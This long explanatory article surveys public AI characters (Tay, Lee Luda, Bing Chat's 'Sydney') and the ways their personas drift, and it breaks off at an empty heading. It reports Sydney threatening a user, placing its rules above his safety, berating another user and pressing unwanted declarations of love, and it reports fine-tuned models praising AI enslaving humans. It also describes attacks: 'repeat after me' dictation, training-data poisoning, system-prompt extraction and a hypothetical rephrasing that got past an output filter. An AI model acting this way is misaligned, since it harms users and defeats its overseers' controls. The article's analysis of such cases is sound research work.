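# Long-running public AI characters as a record of emergent misbehaviour

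## What a public AI character is and how it can change

A public AI character is an AI system that keeps one name and manner across many conversations and that a large audience watches or uses. Examples include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016; Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine; Grok, the chatbot on the social network X; Neuro-sama, an animated streamer whose lines come from a language model; and Replika, an app that gives each user a companion to talk to. Each has at some point produced things its makers did not want, and people who saw them kept a record. People now cite those records in arguments about AI safety, but their value as evidence depends partly on knowing what, if anything, changed in the character.

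A public AI character differs in three ways from an everyday assistant, which can also have a name and a polite manner. First, its identity lasts. People come back expecting the same character and notice when they get a different one. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Neuro-sama's fans prize consistency over human likeness, although no human performer stands behind the avatar. Second, a public character has an audience. Thousands of people may watch one exchange together on a stream, whereas Replika's conversations are private and its audience forms afterwards, when users compare screenshots. Third, it is exposed to people for a long time. A character that talks for hours a day, for years, meets inputs that no test before release included, and its audience has time to learn which inputs make it misbehave. The boundary between assistant and character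 is not sharp. ChatGPT is a tool for most of its users, but some have treated one of its models as a friend with its own personality, and for them it counts as a public character.

### How a language model produces a character

A persona is the pattern of voice, attitudes and self-description that a model produces when it speaks as a character. Researchers use the word loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses it for whatever persists across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. Under that paper's definition, someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, as long as persona and situation together predict the behaviour. By that standard, a streamed character that is rude in a comedy segment and gentle with a grieving viewer has not changed. Persona drift is a change away from the intended persona, within one conversation or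 over months, that the situation does not explain.

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pre-training, the main stage of its training, developers run it over an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. They adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires some model of people. In their example story, Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. After training on enough such text, it can continue the lines of many characters, but it does not yet have a particular character of its own.

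Developers then narrow the range of characters a model plays. They set the text out as a dialogue between a user and a named speaker and let the model supply the speaker's lines. This alone produces a crude chatbot. Developers make it more dependable by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights after the main training. They reinforce replies that fit the intended character and discourage the rest. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in *The Assistant Axis* and concluded that this later training steers a model toward one region in a space of possible personas but "only loosely tethers" it there.

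A company that wants a model to play a character, such as a pirate, usually writes a system prompt rather than training a new model from scratch. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the users' messages. It is part of the context, the whole text a model reads before each reply, which also includes earlier turns, viewers' chat messages and sometimes search results. The model retains nothing between replies. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) describes how the software has to resend the entire conversation each time, and how the oldest text drops out once the conversation exceeds the context's length limit, whether or not that text was important.

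The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same context can produce different replies, and an unchanged character may occasionally make an odd remark.

The output filter comes last. It is a separate check that blocks or replaces the model's output before it reaches the audience. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes several layers of screening: fast classifiers examine inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones analyse what the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews cover the logs. Only the fast layer is much use on a live stream, because the audience will have heard the line before a slower check finishes. A filter does not change the persona. Barred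 content that reaches the audience is a filter failure, whether or not anyone tried to get it through, and this is a separate fault from whatever led the model to write it.

How much to rely on the idea of a character is an open question. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story, but they are unsure how complete that account is. The model might be a neutral engine that only simulates the character, or it might have aims of its own and use the character as a mask. The account still explains why the same weights can produce both a saintly character and a bullying one. Tay and the earliest versions of Replika predate this way of building chatbots, so the account fits them only roughly.

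### Five routes of change

Suppose a small company runs Pim, a fictional quiz host that is cheerful, a little vain and never unkind to contestants. Viewers watch it every night, and subscribers can also chat with it one-on-one. If Pim is cruel one evening, there are five ways this could have happened.

The quickest way for a character to change is through its context. If viewers spend an hour typing jokes about one contestant's spelling, those jokes and Pim's own milder jibes become part of the text from which the model predicts Pim's next line, and a crueller line becomes the likely continuation. The model's weights have not changed, so a restart with an empty context brings the old Pim back. This kind of change can happen without anyone meaning harm. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, drift often followed conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or questions that pressed the model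 to reflect on its own workings.

Stored memory carries a change past the restart. A memory feature saves short notes about a user and pastes them into later contexts, though Natangelo stresses that the model itself has not learnt anything. Suppose a subscriber tells Pim that losers deserve mockery and Pim disagrees, but the software saves only the subscriber's opinion. Pim might open with an insult the next week because that note is now in its context.

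Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested something close to this. They generated conversations in which a user states a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question related to that belief. They gave the model either the full conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, switched in 5.7% of cases with the full conversation and in 41.2% with notes averaging 47 tokens from a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose far less, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

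They mainly blame the extraction step, which keeps the user's claim and loses the reply that corrected it. With Mem0, pushback from the assistant made little difference, but when the user retracted the belief, the rate on moral dilemmas fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. *PersistBench* (2026) calls the general fault memory-induced sycophancy, meaning deference to a user's stored beliefs where they should have no bearing on the answer. The test conversations were short and synthetic, and none involved a character with an audience, so the percentages don't show how often a character like Pim would turn nasty. The tests do show that a few saved notes can distort a model's answers more than the conversation the notes came from.

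Conversations with users change a model's weights only if the developer fine-tunes the model on logs of them or on ratings. If Pim's owners train it on its most-liked clips, and those clips are mean, the model learns to be mean and restarting it does not undo this. The meanness may also spread to other behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by proposing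 that training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Betley and colleagues deliberately built their data to be bad, unlike a set of clips chosen by audience likes, so their experiment shows that training on clips could have this effect but not how often it would.

A developer can also deliberately change a character overnight without changing the weights, by rewriting the system prompt, adjusting the filter or removing a feature. Pim's owners, worried about dull episodes, add the instruction "tease the contestants", and Pim teases a child about a stammer. Many edits are mundane. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites one from September 2024, when Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to describe news from after its training cutoff as unverified or a rumour.

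Other changes hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases from 19 platforms, between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a company altered or ended users' relationships with an AI companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feeling and grief rose immediately afterwards in the related Reddit communities. Unless users lost the companion altogether, the paper counted only changes with a documented negative reaction, so its list omits edits that nobody noticed.

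A character's owners can also replace its model and keep its name. Pim's owners switch to a cheaper model but keep the avatar, voice and system prompt. The new model responds differently to the same instructions, and Pim now sounds contemptuous where it used to sound vain. OpenAI made a similar switch in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users called the successor models "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. The paper reports no known earlier study that had measured whether these impressions were right.

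These routes look much alike to the audience. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community devoted to AI companions, found that about 22% of the discussions of models reported personality drift while the model version stayed the same. The cause could be an unannounced edit, stored memory, a long conversation, chance or the user's own mood. The routes can also overlap inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite work in which system prompts, examples in the context and training data all acted on the same internal representations of traits such as "evil". It helps to look at how long a change lasts and which users see it. A shift that vanishes with a new conversation suggests the context, and one that follows a single user from week to week suggests memory. If Pim changes for everyone on the same day, the developer probably did something, but it could have been a training run,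 an edit or a switch to a new model.

### Misbehaviour that users asked for, provoked or never sought

Suppose Pim produces a slur. If a viewer typed the slur and told Pim to read it out, this is misbehaviour on request, and the fault lies in the failure to refuse or block it. If viewers spent the evening baiting Pim with insults and loaded questions without telling it what to say, they provoked the slur. Tay is the best-known example of provoked misbehaviour. If someone asked for the capital of Peru and Pim answered with the slur, nobody requested or provoked it.

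In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted Replika's harmful replies using a related test, based on who began the exchange. If the AI began it, they class the AI as a perpetrator when it did the harm itself and as an instigator when it encouraged the user to do it. If the user began it, the AI is a facilitator when it joined in or helped, and an enabler when it approved or let the matter pass. Baiting is hard to classify in this scheme because the user starts the exchange but the character does the harm.

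Experimental evidence supports treating compliance and unprompted harm as separate faults. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The compliant models did as users told them but did not show the broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave vile answers to innocent questions. A character that repeats anything on command will therefore not necessarily turn nasty unprompted, and a test for one fault can miss the other.

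The word "emergent" suits only part of this. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that it has no single accepted definition. In complexity science, it refers to new large-scale organisation that allows a shorter description of a system. In writing about language models, it usually describes an ability that is sudden or surprising, or that nobody trained for. Emergent misbehaviour more simply means harmful or unwanted conduct that the developers neither designed nor saw before release.

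Reading out a slur on request hardly counts as emergent misbehaviour, because developers know that users will try it and the model is following instructions as intended. Provoked misbehaviour counts if it differs in kind from the provocation rather than being the known result of a known trick. Misbehaviour that nobody sought is the best candidate, though a line in the system prompt may have called for it, in which case only the users have reason to be surprised. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because their behaviour arises by design. Calling misbehaviour emergent is a guess until someone has established what caused it.

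### What to ask of each case

Learning from such an episode requires asking what happened, how the character came to change, who noticed, what the developer fixed and what remains unknown.

Establishing what happened means recovering the words, the date and as much of the context as survives. Clips tend to keep the output but cut the hour before it, and without that hour nobody can tell whether the character was provoked. Establishing how the behaviour came about takes more evidence. Ezell and colleagues' list for investigators includes the system prompt, the users' messages, any web pages the system retrieved, the filters' outputs, the exact model version, the settings for random sampling and a log of recent changes. Public databases of AI incidents hold little of this, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure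 cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, so they have experts infer likely ones. The inferred causes can be imprecise. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, for which the recorded cause is "distributional bias". That label doesn't show, for instance, whether the instructions to human raters had skewed the training.

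It matters who noticed a problem, because this shows how well the developer's monitoring works. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Cloud incidents are a different kind of failure, and an audience that watches every minute of a stream may well catch a larger share.

The way a developer fixes a behaviour is a clue to how it arose. If removing one line from the system prompt ends the behaviour, that line was probably part of the cause. If the developer only adds words to a blocklist, the underlying tendency may remain but no longer be visible. A developer under pressure may change several things in one day, and then outsiders can't tell which change worked.

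The cause often remains unknown, and it becomes harder to find with time. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. If other companies kept their logs no longer than that, the logs that could show the cause of a case from 2016 or early 2023 are gone. The main evidence is then whatever explanation the developer chose to publish.

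## Tay and Lee Luda: characters provoked into abuse

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler and insulted women on Twitter. It became the standard example of a chatbot that learnt hatred from its audience. In January 2021, the startup Scatter Lab withdrew its Korean chatbot Lee Luda within weeks of launch, after it too had produced abusive messages. Both characters were young women, and in both cases some users set out to make them misbehave. The evidence that those users taught the characters anything is weaker than Tay's fame suggests.

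### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's research division and its Bing team built Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24. Kati London, who led its development, told BuzzFeed News that it was "really designed to be entertainment". Tay wrote on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe in the style of a 19-year-old. It told jokes, gave horoscopes and commented on people's selfies. Its language came from public data, which Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered, and from material by improvisational comedians.

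Tay worked differently from the language models behind later characters. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) describe software that searched a store of recorded exchanges, called "conversation scenarios", for possible answers and then ranked them. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. When BuzzFeed News asked how, London declined to explain and called it part of the "special sauce". On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Remembering each user in this way would not by itself carry one user's insults into a conversation with someone else.

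Tay posted its first message on the morning of 23 March and signed off just after midnight, saying that it needed sleep. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in that time, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the company's first explanation: "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

Microsoft had changed its explanation by 25 March, when Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The company now blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee said his team had stress-tested the bot but had made a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not specify what the team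 had overlooked. The vulnerability could have been a learning system that accepted anything, or one careless command.

Microsoft said it inadvertently put Tay back online during testing on 30 March. According to Fortune, the bot seemed to be stuck in a loop, addressing itself and several other accounts, and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020) explains that the tweets appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers because they mentioned Tay's own username.

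### Poisoning or dictation

The better-known account is that users poisoned Tay's training data. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reports that Tay trained on its conversations and that users coordinated to feed it racist language, partly through a "repeat after me" command that made it repeat whatever they typed. In this account, the skewed data led Tay to use similar language with innocent users. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) likewise holds that Tay "internalized" some of what trolls taught it.

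The rival account attributes Tay's abuse to the "repeat after me" command alone. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and reported that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had just told it to repeat. Davi Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me* (2016), on his security blog flyingpenguin, went further. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". Users would dictate a line, take a screenshot of Tay's reply and crop out the instruction. If so, most of Tay's worst output would be misbehaviour on request, with no change in the character.

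The best evidence for dictation is a timeline that Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He drew on threads from /pol/, a 4chan board whose users enjoy offending people. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours the board's users baited the bot more or less at random. They showed no sign of knowing how it worked, and Thomas saw no evidence that they had poisoned it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board. If ordinary abuse had been enough to corrupt Tay, the effects should have appeared during those first six hours.

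The timeline also qualifies Microsoft's description of a coordinated attack. People did coordinate, by sharing a trick and passing round the results, but they seem to have done so after an accidental discovery.

Thomas at first believed that users had poisoned Tay. His original post said that text entered through the command went into Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it. He withdrew this later the same day because he had searched for cases of Tay reusing such text and found none. He was right to look for reuse, since proof of poisoning would be an offensive phrase that one user fed to Tay and that Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. Microsoft's logs could have shown whether this happened, but outsiders had to rely on search caches, a timeline that Microsoft was deleting, and screenshots, some of which Gizmodo warned might have been doctored.

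The dictation account has weak points too. Ottenheimer published only what he called a small non-random sample, so nobody can check his "almost always". The origin of the command is also uncertain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced it to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot that works from written rules, and inferred that Microsoft had left one of these rules in Tay by mistake. But the ALICE rules he found don't quite fit. ALICE repeated the user's words in response to "repeat this", but answered "repeat after me" with only dots in one version and a refusal to play word games in another. Ottenheimer called Thomas's finding "scientific proof", but Thomas himself said that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong. Years later, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* still described it as unclear whether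 the function was built in or learned.

Academic writing has often assumed that Tay learned from its conversations. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, state that the model retrained itself each time a conversation entered its database. They cite Neff and Nagy for this, but Neff and Nagy say they did not set out to show Tay's inner workings or to explain why it became antisocial. Rivas and colleagues also write that Tay went from finding humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but their own table shows those two tweets more than twelve hours apart. The table holds only four of some 96,000 tweets, and it is easy to pick four from that many that make Tay appear to get steadily worse.

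### The replies nobody dictated

Tay also wrote offensive things that nobody had told it to repeat, so dictation can't fully explain its behaviour. The most quoted example came in what The Guardian described as a long, fairly banal conversation. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum cites this as its example of language that Tay had picked up from trolls.

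Thomas agreed that no user had dictated the reply but read it differently, as a sentence template that the software had filled with associated words. He suggested that Tay, if asked whether Gervais was a Christian, might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. His reading seems more likely, because the reply is garbled in a way that slogans are not, and none of the reports that cite it identifies a user who had fed Tay anything like it.

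New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) describes a case that is harder for the dictation account to explain. When asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. Trolls were feeding Tay Holocaust denial, and a team of comedians is unlikely to have written the line. Still, the reply fits both accounts, because "it was made up" could answer almost any question about whether something happened, and a system that ranks stored replies might have chosen it with no link to the Holocaust.

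On other subjects Tay was inconsistent. The Verge found that within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now". When users mentioned Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, one reply called her a hero and another denied that she was a real woman. Users had not dictated either reply. If Tay had absorbed its abusers' views, its replies should have moved in one direction over the day. If it drew on a large, badly filtered stock of public remarks, it would have produced a mixture like this from the start. But it would also have produced a mixture if trolls had corrupted only part of that stock.

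The original training data therefore deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The BuzzFeed News reporter used Tay for a week before its public release. It answered "Of course" when he asked whether it would kill baby Hitler, and it wrote "If it's textable, its sextable". Those remarks are harmless, but they show that Tay could already talk about Hitler and make sexual innuendos. New America notes that Microsoft never described the training material more precisely than "public data", so outsiders could not check what else was in it.

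A further complication is that Microsoft's staff may have been changing Tay's answers during the day. Gamergate was an online campaign over sexism in video games, and was notorious for harassing women. Early on, Tay seemed to agree with a Gamergate supporter. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with one of a couple of nearly identical replies, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took this as a sign that Tay's team, which included editorial staff, had begun to intervene. Some users believed this and protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

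Thomas thought the reply came from a rule against trolling, and Tay did have such rules. According to Wikipedia, it gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. A rule written before launch would not explain the earlier, friendlier reply, unless that question was worded in a way the rule missed. If staff intervened, they could have caused any shift in Tay's opinions over those 16 hours as easily as the audience could.

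Poisoning is still possible. Thomas quotes a developer whose small chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on, and who traced the change through his logs to one vitriolic user. But a bot can also embarrass its owner without learning anything. Ingram recalls that in 2015 Coca-Cola ran a bot that reposted messages from fans, and the media company Gawker got it to post passages from *Mein Kampf*. The public evidence suggests that most of Tay's worst tweets were closer to the Coca-Cola case, repeating text that users dictated. It doesn't establish what caused the others, though Tay's original data is at least as plausible a cause as its users.

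Tay's successor, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019 and was designed to shut down conversations about politics and religion. IEEE Spectrum reports that if a user persisted, Zo would leave with a line such as "im better than u bye". Microsoft's remedy doesn't show where Tay's bad material came from either, because avoiding a subject works equally well whether the source was trolls, the training data or a command.

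### Xiaoice, the sibling that stayed out of trouble

Microsoft launched an earlier chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014. According to Neff and Nagy, by 2016 it had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Like Tay, it was meant to be moody and opinionated. People turned to it when they were lonely or had lost a job. Its head developer wrote that it had entered "a self-learning and self-growing loop". Yet Xiaoice had caused no comparable scandal by the time Tay launched, and Lee said Microsoft had hoped to repeat Xiaoice's success with Tay.

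Neff and Nagy argue that functionally similar code became "a racist sociopath" as Tay among American users but stayed sociable as Xiaoice on Chinese networks, which are less public. If Xiaoice did learn from its users, its record suggests that learning alone does not make a character abusive and that the audience matters a good deal. Tay's replies on Twitter were immediately public, so a troll could reach more people than someone who coaxed an insult out of Xiaoice in a private chat. New America adds that speech in China is more restricted.

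The comparison between Tay and Xiaoice is very loose, though. The two bots differed in language, training data and prepared answers as well as in audience, and Xiaoice had been running for more than a year before Tay appeared. The published comparisons also do not establish whether Xiaoice had anything like Tay's "repeat after me" feature. If it did not, that difference, rather than the manners of Chinese and American users, might account for most of the contrast.

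### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old college student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Unlike Tay's, its conversations were private, so people compared them through screenshots. Some users on Korean message boards traded ways of drawing it into sexual talk. Others published replies that were contemptuous of minorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the complaints as vulgar language and racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

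Luda replied with messages that people had already written, which suggests that it did not become abusive through users' abuse, as Tay did. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. According to its findings, as reported by Future of Privacy Forum, Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The company then built a separate database of 100 million KakaoTalk messages written by women in their twenties, and Luda selected its replies from that database.

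When Luda insulted a minority, the words had most likely come from a real woman's private chat. A user could provoke such a reply with a leading question, but only by influencing which stored sentence the system selected. Out of context, a remark that someone had made to a boyfriend, perhaps as a joke or in a quarrel, became the stated opinion of a character with about 750,000 users. Nobody could have read all 100 million stored messages beforehand, since at one a second that would take more than three years.

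Luda is therefore weak evidence for learning from an audience, unless "audience" includes people who did not know they were contributing. Scatter Lab had obtained the messages through two earlier apps, Science of Love and Text At. Their terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that this was not explicit consent because users could not have foreseen a chatbot. The company had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. It was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

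On 28 April 2021 the commission found eight violations of the privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages it had used. The total consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million, according to the privacy blogger Dissent (2021), quoting the Yonhap news agency. It was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, and its chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case. The penalty was for the handling of private messages, and the commission did not rule on hate speech or decide why particular replies had been hateful.

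Scatter Lab brought Luda back in October 2022 with a generative model, which composes replies instead of choosing them from a store of people's old text messages. The change replaced both the stored messages and the method of choosing among them, so even if the new Luda were always polite, that would not show which of the two had been at fault in the old version.

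## Bing Chat in February 2023: hostility in long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Within a week, some testers were posting screenshots in which it insulted or threatened them. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and people came to use that name for the hostile, emotional character that sometimes replaced the polite search assistant. Unlike Tay and the first Lee Luda, which selected stored replies, Bing Chat used a large language model to compose each reply from the text in its context. Microsoft blamed the behaviour on very long conversations and limited their length ten days after launch. Long conversations explain some of the hostility, but one of the best-known threats came in reply to a single message.

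### From the launch to the turn limits

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing as a "copilot for the web" that would answer questions and write text as well as list links. Microsoft let testers in gradually from a waiting list. According to its description of its safety work, *The new Bing* (2023), the chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March. Before each reply, the software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a system prompt, which Microsoft called the metaprompt.

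Within days, testers had persuaded the chatbot to print what looked like that system prompt. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, revealed the codename Sydney, and Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posted a long list of rules. Willison (2023) reproduced the list in *Bing*. One rule prohibited the chatbot from disclosing the name Sydney, and another required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Much of the text was probably genuine, since several people extracted nearly the same version by different methods, though the model may have invented parts.

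The dispute over the current year took place on 12 February. Von Hagen posted a threat from the chatbot on 14 February, and that evening Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, began the conversation that made Sydney famous. Microsoft published its first explanation on 15 February. Roose's column and transcript appeared the next day, and the turn limits followed on 17 February.

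Much of the early evidence consisted of screenshots, which are easy to fake. But The Verge judged that many of the reports were true, because there were also screen recordings and its own staff had recorded similar exchanges. Roose published his full transcript except for some notes about links. The only record of the other two exchanges is what users chose to post.

### A threat in reply to one message

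Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked the chatbot in one message what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot ran separate searches for his name and "Bing Chat", then correctly listed his university and his recent tweet about the rules. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. It also wrote "I will not harm you unless you harm me first" and threatened to report him to the authorities.

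The screenshot shows no earlier messages, and the reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked rules allow only at the start of a conversation, so this was very probably the first exchange of a session. *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users* (Time, 2023) quotes a differently worded reply that also called him a threat, so he seems to have received such an answer more than once.

Von Hagen's question was loaded, since it pitted the chatbot's rules against his safety, but nobody had told the chatbot to threaten him. Some of the menace may also have come from the model mixing a rule about harmful requests into an answer about a harmful person. The leaked rules cover requests for harmful content, and immediately after "unless you harm me first", the reply closely paraphrases them, including the offer to perform a task "with a disclaimer".

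### An argument about the year

The second exchange began when a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. It gave the current date correctly but placed it before the release, saying "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Fortune, 2023). When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed the year to 2022. It then suggested that the user's phone might have a virus.

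Willison quotes or describes 12 messages from the user but calls part of this a set of highlights, so the conversation may have been longer. In his version, the chatbot started scolding the user at the eighth message, with "You are wasting my time and yours". It later said the user had "not been a good user", demanded an apology, and supplied a button with the apology already written on it.

The user did little to provoke this. The sharpest thing they wrote was "you are wrong trust me on this one", and near the end they were asking how they could help the chatbot believe them. The quarrel grew out of the chatbot's mistaken claim that it was 2022. Once the context held several confident statements of that claim, another was a likely continuation, and a user who kept objecting began to look like the difficult party in an argument. The chatbot also repeated the user's phrase "Trust me on this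 one" back to them.

### Roose's two hours

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a session of about two hours. The transcript is about 10,000 words long and contains 61 messages from Roose. He admits in the column that he pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone". He told The Ringer (2023), in *Bing chatbot gone wild and why AI could be the story*, that he had already seen other testers' screenshots.

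The most quoted line, "I want to be alive", came in the chatbot's reply to Roose's 16th message. He had introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind where people hide their darkest traits, and asked the chatbot to tap into its own and "be as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, warned that "this is not the real me" and then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. Roose had come close to requesting this misbehaviour, and he went on to ask what destructive acts the shadow self would enjoy. An output filter deleted three of the chatbot's answers after they had begun to appear, but a similar list of destructive acts got through when he rephrased the question as a hypothetical.

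The chatbot declared its love much later, in answer to Roose's 44th message. The transcript shows some lead-up, though Roose wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere". The two had agreed to be friends, and when the chatbot asked whether Roose liked it, he said he trusted it and liked it. He then asked for a secret it had never told anyone. In fiction, a conversation like this often leads to a confession of love.

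He is harder to blame for what followed. He tried to change the subject four times, but the chatbot kept returning to love. It told him that he and his wife did not love each other. When he asked which programming languages it knew, it listed a few and then regretted that it did not know "the language of love". Of its last 18 replies, 15 ended with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" By then the context was full of the chatbot's own pleading, which made it likely to keep pleading.

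The chatbot stopped asking for love when the user requested help buying a rake. It ran a search and gave several paragraphs of ordinary, sensible advice, but two messages later it was asking for love again.

### Microsoft's explanation

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about its first week of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of "15 or more questions" the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into an unintended tone. It said this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. According to Microsoft, the second problem took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not run into it.

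This fits Roose's conversation fairly well. His transcript is long and repetitive, and the chatbot's warmth followed his own. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love, but that the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

The account fits the other two exchanges less well. Von Hagen needed only one message, so if the model was reflecting the suspicion in his question, it can do so without a long session. In the argument about the year, the user was civil until the chatbot turned it into a quarrel. Willison describes another short case, in which a user asked the chatbot to recall their previous conversation. It said it could, then produced a blank box. By the user's third message it was lamenting its lost memories, and by the fifth it was asking "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" The chatbot expressed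 distress rather than hostility, but it departed just as clearly from its intended persona.

Microsoft's figures on session length are little help in estimating how common the hostility was, because the company did not publish the share of sessions that turned hostile. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more. Sessions of at least 15 messages were therefore uncommon but not extremely rare, at about a tenth of the total. It is unclear whether "messages" included the chatbot's replies. If so, 15 messages would be only seven or eight questions.

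Willison suggested, more specifically, that the system prompt might have dropped out of the context in a long conversation, leaving nothing to maintain the persona. Roose's transcript counts against this. In the message that declares its love, the chatbot also renounces its duty to give "informative, visual, logical and actionable responses", and those four adjectives appear in the same order in the leaked rules. Either the rules were still in its context at the 44th message or training had fixed their wording in its weights. Either way, the chatbot could still reproduce wording from its instructions when it departed from its persona.

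### The turn limits

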